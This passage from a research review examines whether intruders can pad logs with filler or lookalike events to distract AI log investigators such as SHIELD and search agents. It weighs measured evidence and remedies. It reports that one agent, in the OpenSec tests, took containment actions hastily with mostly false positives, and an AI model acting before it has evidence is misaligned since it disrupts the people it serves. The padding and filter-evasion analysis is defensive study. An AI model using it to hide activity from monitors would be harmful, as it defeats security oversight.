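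| Padding | Relevant line in the top 15 | Median rank of the first relevant line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 8 |
| 10% | 100% | 8 |
| 25% | 90% | 8 |
| 50% | 90% | 9 |

Padding made the lists only somewhat worse, although even without it an analyst typically had to read seven other lines first. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the test used very few sessions, perhaps only ten, so the fall from 100% to 90% could come from a single session.

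Averaging explains why padding lowers recall. Suppose the anomalous lines carry a share *s* of the total weight in a session, and the added lines carry *p* times the session's original weight. The anomalous share becomes

$$s' = \frac{s}{1+p}$$

A share that starts at 40% falls to 27% when *p* = 0.5 and to 3.6% when *p* = 10. Ndichu and colleagues acknowledge that this design is inherently vulnerable to flooding, but did not test padding above 50%.

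The NLLog result is a poor guide to how much filler would harm a language model that reads the log directly, because such a model gives more attention to lines that match the question. The result also provides little evidence about the effect of lookalike lines, because the researchers did not choose the added lines to resemble the anomaly.

The datasets limit the result too, because the anomalies in HDFS and BGL are technical faults, such as a crashed operating system or a block of data that was not copied in time, rather than attacks. Ndichu and colleagues also evaluated NLLog on security alerts from eight staged attacks, but they did not pad those alerts.

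Researchers also tested a slower kind of contamination, in which added text changes the statistics NLLog uses to identify rare words. The F1 score fell only slightly, from 99.81% to 99.79% on HDFS and from 97.72% to 97.51% on BGL. But the estimated probability of an anomaly changed substantially for some sessions, by up to 0.78 on HDFS and 0.61 on BGL. When the researchers calculated the statistics from clean logs and then kept them fixed, the scores returned to their original values.

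### A reasoning model behind a filter

*From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to a language model investigating an attack. Its system, SHIELD, uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by default, but most of the log never reaches that model. A small model trained on attack-free logs first scores how unusual each event is, and SHIELD keeps at most three half-hour windows. The reasoning model picks out suspicious commands from what remains. A program then collects up to 500 events connected with those commands, and the reasoning model uses them to identify the malicious processes, files and addresses and describe the attack.

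The researchers added between 1,000 and 4,000 fake events to the CADETS log from DARPA's E3 exercise. They used an existing method that makes the activity around malicious items resemble that around harmless ones. Without padding, SHIELD identified 15 of the 47 malicious items and raised no false alarms. The results did not change until the researchers had added more than 1,000 events. With 4,000, SHIELD identified 14 items and raised three false alarms.

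This is encouraging for defenders, but it comes from a single test on a single log, and one missed item may be chance. SHIELD also missed 32 of the 47 items before any padding, so the 15 it found may have been the most obvious and the hardest to hide.

The result is hard to interpret because the filter leaves at most 500 events for the final step, so the reasoning model cannot have read most of the 4,000 fake ones in that step. The researchers credit SHIELD's design, including the written account of the attack, which gives the model a second way to check its answer. They may be right, but they did not repeat the padding test without the filter or without the written account. The test shows that the whole system withstood this padding, but not how DeepSeek-R1 would have done if it had read all the fake events.

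### Agents that search noisier logs

Neither test involved an agent that chooses its own searches. The closest evidence on such agents comes from *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which prepared three versions of the logs from 23 attacks. The clean version keeps only the core evidence, the noisy version adds a sample of harmless or distracting activity, and the raw version covers a broader stretch of the original log. An agent searches the records and reconstructs the steps of the attack in order.

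The table gives average scores for GPT-5.5. "Evidence found" is the share of attack steps for which the agent saw at least one supporting record. "Grouping" measures how well it sorted the records into the right steps, where 1 is the best score.

| Attack length | Evidence found: clean → noisy → raw | Grouping: clean → noisy → raw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 steps | 1.00 → 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.66 → 0.57 |
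| 6 to 15 steps | 1.00 → 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.49 → 0.48 |
| 16 or more steps | 0.94 → 0.85 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.59 → 0.53 |

GPT-5.5 found less of the evidence as the surrounding activity increased, and had more trouble organising the records. On medium-length attacks, the evidence it found fell by only 4 points from the clean to the noisy version, while its grouping score fell by 41 points. This suggests irrelevant activity can do harm even after an agent has retrieved the right records.

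Some of the decline was unavoidable, since an agent will almost always find the evidence in a log that contains little else. The groups are also small, with twelve short attacks, six medium ones and five long ones. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found more of the evidence in the noisier versions of the medium attacks (0.75, 0.82 and 0.84). But for both short and long attacks, all six models found less in the noisy version than in the clean one, so the overall pattern is fairly convincing. However, the added activity was ordinary and was not chosen to mislead the agent.

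In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the comparison by removing records instead of adding them. They built logs for 56 simulated attacks from published incident reports and tested eleven models on ten of these logs. The ten logs have 109,000 to 231,000 records each, of which 0.08% are malicious. The agent receives three leads, two of them from harmless activity, and must support each claim in its report with specific records.

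In one comparison, the researchers removed all the records from separate network monitoring. The supporting records they had identified for 32 attack actions were the same in both versions. All five GPT models retrieved sufficient evidence for more of these actions without the network records, as expected if surrounding records make evidence harder to find. But another model, MiniMax-M3, retrieved sufficient evidence for only 13 actions, down from 20. In one of its investigations, with a different agent framework, it queried a web log that was no longer there and never found evidence that was still available. Removing a type of log removes records that help a model find the evidence, as well as irrelevant ones.

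Another comparison removed only harmless records, equal in number to the records containing the evidence for one attack action. Across the eleven models, the share of actions that the reports properly supported fell by 2.9 points. Removing harmless records should have raised that share if they distracted the agents, but the comparison probably removed very few. The ten logs average only 147 malicious records each, and the evidence for one action would usually be a fraction of those.

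Two investigations of nearly the same log can differ substantially. A model supported an action using the full log in 81 cases, but failed to do so in 21 of them after the removal. In 10 other cases, it succeeded only after the removal. Anyone who investigated a log once with padding and once without could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the padding.

### From laboratory distractors to padded logs

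The argument that an intruder could defeat a log investigator by padding needs seven steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. Irrelevant text makes many models less accurate, especially when it resembles the evidence. This is measured, though mostly on word problems and documents.
2. An intruder who controls an account or a process can produce enough convincing events. This is plausible, but both padding studies edited recorded logs and did not generate the events on a live machine.
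3. These events distract a model reading a log in the way that similar passages distract it in a document. This is plausible, since AuditBench's models often mistook harmless events with suspicious names for attacks.
4. An investigator finds less of the same attack when more activity surrounds it. This is measured for agents that search records, with ordinary activity, but untested for models that read chunks.
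5. Padding that an intruder has chosen does more harm than the same amount of ordinary activity. This is untested, because neither padding study made the comparison.
6. The harm remains after software has filtered the log. This is measured only in the SHIELD test, where little harm remained.
7. The intruder gains more from the confusion than it loses by leaving extra traces. This is untested.

The most important comparison for deciding whether padding is a distinct threat is between events an intruder chooses and ordinary activity. If the chosen events do no more harm than ordinary ones, padding is equivalent to investigating a busier network.

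Padding cannot lengthen any single input to a model that reads fixed-size chunks, so the harm that Du and colleagues attributed to length alone would not increase. But padding does change the mixture of events in each chunk and the distance between the traces of the attack. If fewer traces share a chunk, the model may fail to connect them even if nothing distracts it. A few lookalikes might also cause much of the harm, if the pattern that Gao and colleagues found in documents holds for logs. Anand and colleagues note that AuditBench contains no attacks designed to evade language models, so it cannot settle either point.

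Padding matters to an agent that queries a database if it matches the agent's searches or makes the agent spend effort on false leads. In Wang and colleagues' tests, each response held at most 32 kilobytes. An agent could ask for more, but its total output was limited to 50,000 tokens. When more records match a search, the agent must therefore either make more requests or leave more records unread.

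Strong agents can cope with some false leads. In the same tests, the searches supplied with the three leads returned enough evidence for 16.4% of the attack actions that the full logs could support. GPT-6 Astra continued the investigation and raised this to 80.3%, even though two of the three leads were false. It is not known how well it would do with two hundred false leads.

Agents may also depend too much on the alerts they receive. In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 models examined copies of disks from compromised machines, together with alerts from a security product. They reliably found the problems that the alerts revealed but struggled to find intrusions that had raised none. A large number of false alerts could plausibly draw such an agent away from an intrusion that raised no alert, but the benchmark did not test this.

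### False alarms from added chunks

Padding can also cause trouble without distracting the model at all. On the OpTC logs in AuditBench, GPT-5 flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks as malicious, a rate of 8.28%. Suppose an intruder's padding adds 1,000 chunks, and the model misjudges them at the same rate:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.0828 \approx 83$$

If the model also flags the one chunk that contains the attack, an analyst receives 84 reports, of which one is real. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 14 hours. Recall is 100%, but precision is 1.2%.

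The figure of 83 is rough. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 50 to 140 if the 145 chunks were independent, and the true range is probably wider because they came from only ten recordings. The rate also depends on the log and the model. On logs from the benchmark's own machines, GPT-5 flagged 3 of 21 harmless chunks (14%), while GPT-5 mini flagged none.

A single machine would produce 1,000 chunks in about 46 minutes at the pace of the 145 harmless chunks, which covered only 400 seconds of activity on individual machines. Over a full day, it would produce about 31,000 chunks and 2,600 false alarms, even without padding. No team could use the model to read everything in this way, so a team would give it only the logs from a short period around an alert. Padding would add to the false alarms only if it fell within that period.

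Added events might also raise alarms at a different rate from the ordinary events behind the 8.28% figure. Dull, repetitive events might raise almost none, while events that resemble an attack might raise many more than 83. The alarms would probably not be independent. If the model misclassifies one event, it may misclassify a thousand copies of it, and an analyst who recognised the copies could dismiss them together, which is much less work than checking 83 unrelated alarms.

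False alarms do more harm when an agent can act on them. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models that could take steps to contain an attack. GPT-5.2 did so in all 40 of its trials, with a false positive rate of 82.5%, and usually before it had gathered enough evidence. These trials included instructions hidden in the evidence, which are a different attack from padding, so the rate does not apply to padding. But an agent this quick to act could cause real disruption when it investigates a padded log.

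### How padding can expose the intruder

Every added event is also a record of something the intruder did. It may share a username, process or network address with the attack, and an investigator can follow that link from the padding to the real traces. The calculation above treats the added chunks as harmless, so it counts every alarm about them as false. In a real investigation, some of those alarms could lead to the intruder.

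SHIELD works partly by following such connections. The fake events in its padding test involved items that belonged to the attack, so they gave the system more links to follow. This may help explain why it still found 14 of the 15 items. If the fake events also linked harmless items to malicious ones, they could explain the three false alarms too, but the paper does not examine those alarms.

Unusual volume can also attract attention. Anand and colleagues read the models' explanations for their most common false alarms and found that some cited a large amount of activity in a short time as suspicious. A model that responds this way might well notice a sudden flood of events, but it might also focus on the flood and overlook a quiet attack elsewhere in the log. The explanations were for harmless events, so they do not show which would happen.

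Padding also leaves the original evidence in place, provided the log has room for it, so a second model, a better query or a person could still find it. Wang and colleagues simulated an intruder who instead deletes the records that prove a particular action. The share of attack actions that the remaining records could support fell from 97.3% to 85.3%, and no investigator could have recovered the difference.

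An intruder therefore has to weigh distracting the model against the risk of being noticed. Filler attracts little suspicion but does little to distract strong models. Lookalikes distract models more, but because they resemble an attack, they are more likely to set off an alarm and start the investigation the intruder wanted to avoid. The balance probably depends on how much similar activity the network already produces. A few more unusual commands would attract little notice where administrators run them all day, but on a quiet server they might be the first sign that something was wrong.

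## Trials of remedies

A security team can make a model that investigates logs harder to distract by changing its instructions, training it differently, or removing irrelevant events before it reads the log. Researchers have tried each approach, mostly on arithmetic problems and document collections. Of the remedies below, only SHIELD has been tested on logs with events added to mislead it, so any claim about how the others would perform against an intruder is an inference.

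### Instructions and votes

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, an instruction at the start of the prompt. It told the model to solve school math problems and added: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Telling the model to solve the problems made no significant difference alone, so the improvement came from the added sentence. They also tried a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence, and a majority vote over 20 answers. The table shows the results for code-davinci-002 with one irrelevant sentence in each problem.

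| Method | Accuracy | Solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4% | 6% |
| … with the instruction | 77.8% | 15% |
| … with a distractor in the worked example | 76.8% | 14% |
| … with a majority vote | 88.1% | 30% |
| Least-to-most | 77.5% | 18% |
| … with the instruction | 80.6% | 25% |
| … with a distractor in the worked example | 80.7% | 28% |
| … with a majority vote | 93.4% | 45% |

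The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but newer evidence offers little support for this kind of remedy. *Lost in the Noise* tested a prompt designed to help models find information in large collections, using three models and three kinds of distractor. In eight of the nine combinations, the prompt changed the average score by between −27% and +3%. In the ninth, the smallest DeepSeek model made a large relative gain from a very low starting score. An instruction to ignore irrelevant events also doesn't help a model identify them, so it would probably do little against irrelevant events that look relevant.

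Voting helped more because the model's errors were inconsistent. With either prompting method, at least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems. But a vote helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives 21 independent verdicts of "malicious" or "benign" on the same log. If each verdict has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 97% of the time. If padding lowers that chance to 40%, the majority is right only 17% of the time, less often than a single verdict.

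Even so, someone who could choose among the irrelevant sentences would have defeated the best method on 55 of the 100 problems.

### Naming what to ignore

*Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024) made the instruction more specific. The method splits a problem into statements with at most one number each. A small language model measures how similar each statement is to the question and to the other statements. If either similarity is below 0.5, the main model must say whether the statement is relevant. The final prompt starts with the main model's replies and an instruction to ignore whatever it judged irrelevant.

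In their example, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the task is to find Steve's new height in inches. The similarity test flags Mary's height but also Steve's growth. The method gets the right answer, 72, only if the main model treats the growth as relevant.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo and handwritten worked examples, the method raised accuracy by 5.1 and 7.8 points on two sets of GSM-IC problems. It also raised accuracy by 6.0 points on GSM8K, where only some problems contain irrelevant statements. Part of the benefit may therefore come from examining the problem twice.

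This method looks weak against an intruder because it checks only the statements that do not resemble the rest of the problem. A hard distractor would score above the threshold and pass unchecked. The method would also need nearly a thousand extra model calls for a 1,000-line chunk of a log if most of the lines were unlike the question.

### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues split the task into two calls. In the first, the model copies out everything in the long input that is relevant to the question. In the second, it gets only the question and what it copied, so it solves the problem from a short prompt.

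One trial tested whether reciting the evidence helps Mistral 7B solve school arithmetic problems accompanied by up to 26,250 tokens of essays. With the full 26,250 tokens, reciting raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no essays, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a few points of the larger gain probably had nothing to do with length.

The gains were smaller for a stronger model on a harder test. GPT-4o answered two sets of RULER questions about document collections. On the harder set, reciting the evidence raised accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and by about 2 points at 128,000. It made no difference on the easier set at 128,000 tokens.

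The method depends on the first call retrieving the evidence. Du and colleagues left the open-weight models out of the RULER results because these models often failed to do so, which made their answers worse than without the method. A log investigator could have the same problem. It may not recognize a scheduled task as evidence until it has connected the task with a stolen password, and anything missing from the first call's output is also missing from the second call. The method should remove most filler, including padding that only lengthens the log. Lookalikes are a greater problem, since the model would probably copy them along with the real traces.

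### Sharpening attention

Gao and colleagues tried to sharpen attention by widening the gaps between attention scores, but this lowered accuracy. They note that this kind of change usually works only if the model is trained with it.

They conclude that simple changes made while a model is running cannot solve the problem. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one model and one type of change, and the head masking that Kukreja and colleagues tested did recover some of the lost accuracy.

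Sharpening would be a poor defense against an intruder even if a model tolerated it. It shifts attention toward whatever scores highest, which may be a lookalike rather than the real trace.

### Training models to find the useful part

*Lost in the Noise* also reports an attempt to remove the weakness through training. The researchers built a dataset in which some questions came with distractors, some with helpful hints, some with both and some with neither. They trained three open-weight models on it using several methods.

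Training the models to imitate sample solutions lowered their average score by between 23% and 41% in eight of nine combinations of model and distractor. The researchers attribute the drop to forgetting, meaning that the models lost abilities they already had.

Reinforcement learning worked better. In this method, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. The first version rewarded only correct final answers, which a model can reach by luck or from memory even if a distractor confused its reasoning. The second version therefore added a "rationale-aware" reward. The model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information between two markers, and another model compared this passage with a reference to decide whether it earned the reward.

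Each cell in the table gives the average score before training, after training with the answer reward, and after training with both rewards.

| Model | Random document | Random chat history | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 → 38.1 → 44.7 | 34.8 → 39.2 → 40.8 | 24.6 → 31.5 → 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 → 19.5 → 23.9 | 23.0 → 21.6 → 26.5 | 6.3 → 23.4 → 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.5 → 46.2 → 47.6 | 49.4 → 50.3 → 50.5 | 41.6 → 42.3 → 44.4 |

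(The paper gives 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents and both rewards, but the eleven scores behind that average give 44.7.)

Using both rewards gave the best average in every case. With hard distractors, though, the second reward added only about 2 points over the answer reward alone. The largest model also gained least, between 1 and 3 points in total, so the method may not help already strong models much.

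The DeepSeek model's rise from 6.3 to 25.6 looks dramatic because these averages are again harmonic means. Its ordinary average still recovered substantially, from 26.8 to 42.4, compared with 48.5 for the untrained model without distractors.

Some of these gains may come from extra practice instead of greater resistance to distractors, because every run used the same dataset. To separate the two, the researchers would need to give a model the same amount of training on clean questions only. The share of distracted reasoning did fall during training with both rewards, which suggests that at least part of the gains come from resistance.

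The gains seem unlikely to carry over to padding. The researchers used the same procedure to write the hard distractors for training and testing, although the questions came from different sources. An intruder's events would not follow that procedure. Training an investigator this way would also require many logs with the real traces marked, because the second reward depends on knowing which information is useful.

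### Screening documents with a small model

Another option is to remove distractors before the model sees them. *Lost in the Noise* tested three methods in which language models refine the prompt or keep organized notes. The methods helped little and sometimes discarded information the task required. The paper points out that the language models doing this work are themselves easily distracted.

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) instead uses a specialized classifier, the "Sieve", alongside the "Sage", an 8-billion-parameter language model that writes the answers. The Sieve has about one fifty-fourth as many parameters as the Sage. It reads the question and the retrieved documents together and estimates the probability that the documents contain distracting material. If the estimate is at least 50%, the system refuses to answer without running the Sage. Otherwise, the Sage either answers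 or reports that the evidence is missing.

On medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 from a model that earlier researchers had trained to refuse when it lacked evidence. The system also refused correctly 289 times, compared with 108 for the earlier model.

This caution led to fewer correct answers. On questions the documents could answer, the earlier model attempted 91.4% and got 50.9% of those right, or about 47% overall. The new system attempted 86.2% and got 46.0% of those right, or about 40% overall. It made far fewer mistakes mainly by refusing more often. Refusing may suit a medical assistant, but it leaves an attack undetected when the task is to investigate a log.

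Most of the text that Won and colleagues call distracting would count as contradicting text in this report. Two of their three document types contain a wrong answer or deny the right one. Only the third, which shifts the facts to a different subject, resembles a hard distractor. They trained the Sieve only on documents that contain a wrong answer, but it also recognized the other two types, so it learned something more general than one pattern. Still, the results are stronger evidence about detecting contradictions than about ignoring irrelevant events, which rarely contradict anything.

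In a follow-up test, instead of refusing to answer, the system tried to clean the document sets that the Sieve had flagged. It removed each of the five retrieved documents in turn, ran the Sieve again on the other four, and then passed a cleaned set to the Sage. This raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7% on 113 flagged sets of web search results.

That approach works only if there are few documents and only one is distracting. If two are, removing either one leaves the other. A 1,000-line log chunk contains 499,500 possible pairs of lines, too many for the system to try, and an intruder could add far more than two lookalikes. A single suspicious event might also make the system reject an entire chunk, including the real traces.

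### A small log in SHIELD

An invented log illustrates how SHIELD, the system from *From Alerts to Intelligence*, filters events. The log covers two and a half hours, with ten events per half hour, and the intruder's program is called "upd".

SHIELD first scores how unusual each event is. It then scores each half hour by averaging the scores of the most unusual tenth of its events, which here is a single event. SHIELD drops any half hour that scores below a threshold set from attack-free logs, say 0.3, and keeps at most the three highest-scoring of the rest.

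| Start | Events | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 disk checks | 0.1 | No (below threshold) |
| 9:30 | 6 disk checks; the web server saves upd; a shell starts upd; upd reads the password file; upd contacts an outside address | 0.9 | Yes |
| 10:00 | 7 disk checks; an administrator's new script reads a file 3 times | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10:30 | 8 disk checks; an updater contacts its maker twice | 0.5 | Yes |
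| 11:00 | 9 disk checks; the intruder logs in with a stolen password | 0.4 | No (fourth place) |

Thirty events remain. SHIELD merges events that differ only in time, and records the first time, last time and count. If one program makes all the disk checks, the 21 that remain become a single line. The script's three reads become another line, and the updater's two connections become a third. The four events involving upd all differ, so the log is now seven lines long.

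The language model reads these seven lines and picks out highly suspicious commands, in this case the one that started upd. A program then collects the events connected with that command. It finds upd starting, reading the password file and contacting the outside address. It also traces the upd file and finds the web server saving it. Nothing else in the log is connected to these, so the search ends with four events. On a real log, it continues until it reaches about 500 events.

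SHIELD also looks up how often the same commands appeared in the attack-free logs. The web server may have saved thousands of files before, while upd has never run. The language model receives these counts along with the four events. It writes an account of the attack, lists the steps and names the malicious items. A program then searches for those names in the three half-hour periods that were kept.

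The result is a correct account of the break-in that omits the login at 11:00, since the language model never saw it.

On a real log, THEIA from DARPA's E3 exercise, SHIELD's first stage cut 9.5 million events to about 1.2 million. SHIELD found 68 of the 123 malicious items and raised three false alarms. The whole process took about five minutes and cost five cents. Flash, an earlier detector that does not use a language model, found 117 of the items but raised 21,815 false alarms.

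Fifty of the 55 items SHIELD missed ran the same command, which the log had recorded without its details, so the filter did not necessarily cause the misses. The record of normal activity seems important for avoiding false alarms, because they surged when the researchers removed it.

Two of SHIELD's stages should limit some kinds of padding. Merging reduces many identical events from one process to a single line, and the search for connected events leaves out activity unrelated to the suspicious command. Merging would help much less if the added events came from many processes, because SHIELD merges only events that share the same process and object.

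The limit of three half hours is a more serious weakness. In the invented log, the login was left out because harmless but unusual activity at 10:00 and 10:30 scored higher. Padding might have the same effect without confusing the language model. The padding test in the previous section, in which SHIELD lost only one of 15 items, does not settle this, because the fake events disguised the surroundings of malicious items and were not designed to make other half hours look more suspicious.

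### Searching with prepared queries

Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, filter by content instead of by how unusual an event is. Their system has a library of queries, each designed to find one type of suspicious activity. It groups and counts the matching events, and stores each query's result as a short summary. For each question about the incident, it retrieves the seven summaries closest in meaning and gives them to a language model. (Cadet and colleagues call these summaries chunks, but they are not fixed-size slices of a log.)

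In one case with 3,694 events, an alert summary identified a suspicious network address. A login summary linked that address to a user and a computer, and a download summary showed the same address fetching a malicious script. No single source contained all of this information, but the model could connect the summaries through the shared address.

The researchers tested the system on 17 malware incidents from training exercises. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of the expected answers, DeepSeek V3 found 89%, and GPT-5.2 found 68%. In a staged attack on a company network, the two best models each found 25 of 26 steps and reported no false steps.

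More summaries did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4 found 39% of the expected answers with one summary and 94% with either seven or fourteen. Five of the eight models lost between 1 and 5 points when the number of summaries rose from seven to fourteen. This could be mild distraction, but fourteen summaries of the largest incident were too long for the GPT models, which may explain part of their loss.

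The comparison with raw logs does not show that retrieval made the models less distractible, because the models given raw logs received only part of them. On the case above, Claude Sonnet 4 found 100% of the expected answers with retrieval and 50% when it read raw logs. But the raw version contained only the first 158 events, and the evidence about the intruder's servers came later, so the model could not have found it. The four GPT models all received just 22 raw events, even though GPT-4o's context window is about sixteen times as long as the original GPT-4's.

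Like other prepared searches, the system can also miss what its queries weren't written to find. A gap in one of the queries left out the one step that both of the best models missed. Cadet and colleagues developed the query library for the attacks they tested and checked each query against known attack data. A new kind of attack would need new queries, so their results show how well the system works when someone has anticipated the attack.

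Only padding that matches a query would reach the model, as with other systems that search a log. The summaries rank values by frequency, so if their length is limited, many frequent harmless values could push a rare malicious one off the list.

### What a filter can lose

Every filter can discard real traces along with the noise. Suppose a filter keeps a share *k* of the attack events. A model that reads the whole log finds a share *r* of them, and a model that reads the filtered log finds a share *r′* of those that remain. Filtering improves recall only if

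$$k\,r' > r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k > \frac{r}{r'}$$

If filtering raises the model's success rate from 60% to 80%, the filter must keep more than 75% of the attack events to be worth using. If an attack leaves a single trace and the filter drops it, no improvement in the model's judgement will help.

Milder reduction can also hurt performance. When Anand and colleagues condensed the logs in AuditBench, one model did better on every task, but another did worse on most of them.

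A security team would estimate *k* from past attacks, but *k* could be much lower for the next attack if the intruder knows the filter and chooses actions that it tends to discard. Learning how a filter works may be easy, since SHIELD's paper gives its window length and cut-offs, and Cadet and colleagues have published their query library. The intruder would know less about the parts that depend on a particular network, such as SHIELD's record of normal activity, until they had spent time inside that network.

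Two precautions would reduce the risk, though none of these studies tested them. A team can keep the discarded events in storage, so that the filter determines only what the model reads first. It can also have the model read a random tenth of the discarded chunks. A trace hidden in a discarded chunk would have a one in ten chance of reaching the model, even if the intruder knew exactly how the filter worked.

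In the table below, the last column is inference except where it mentions a test.

| Remedy | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text | Gained 3 to 5 points on arithmetic in 2023 (Shi and colleagues) | The model still has to recognize lookalikes |
| Majority vote over 20 answers | Gained about 16 points in the same tests | Makes matters worse once most answers are wrong |
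| Naming irrelevant statements | Gained 5 to 8 points on arithmetic in 2024 (Wu and colleagues) | Does not check statements that resemble the question |
| Reciting the evidence first | Gained up to 31 points for a small model and up to 4 for GPT-4o (Du and colleagues) | Loses any trace missed in the first call, and may copy lookalikes |
| Sharpening attention | Lowered accuracy (Gao and colleagues) | Would also strengthen a lookalike that outscores the evidence |
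| Rewarding use of the right information | Large gains for small models, 1 to 3 points for the largest (*Lost in the Noise*) | An intruder's events may differ from those used in training |
| Screening documents with a classifier | Less than half as many wrong answers on medical questions, but fewer right ones (Won and colleagues) | One suspicious event could cause it to reject a whole chunk |
| SHIELD's staged filtering | Few false alarms; lost 1 of 15 items in a padding test (*From Alerts to Intelligence*) | Unusual activity elsewhere could push the real traces out of the three windows |
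| Prepared queries | Up to 94% of expected answers found in 17 incidents (Cadet and colleagues) | Misses attacks that no query covers; one gap cost a step in testing |
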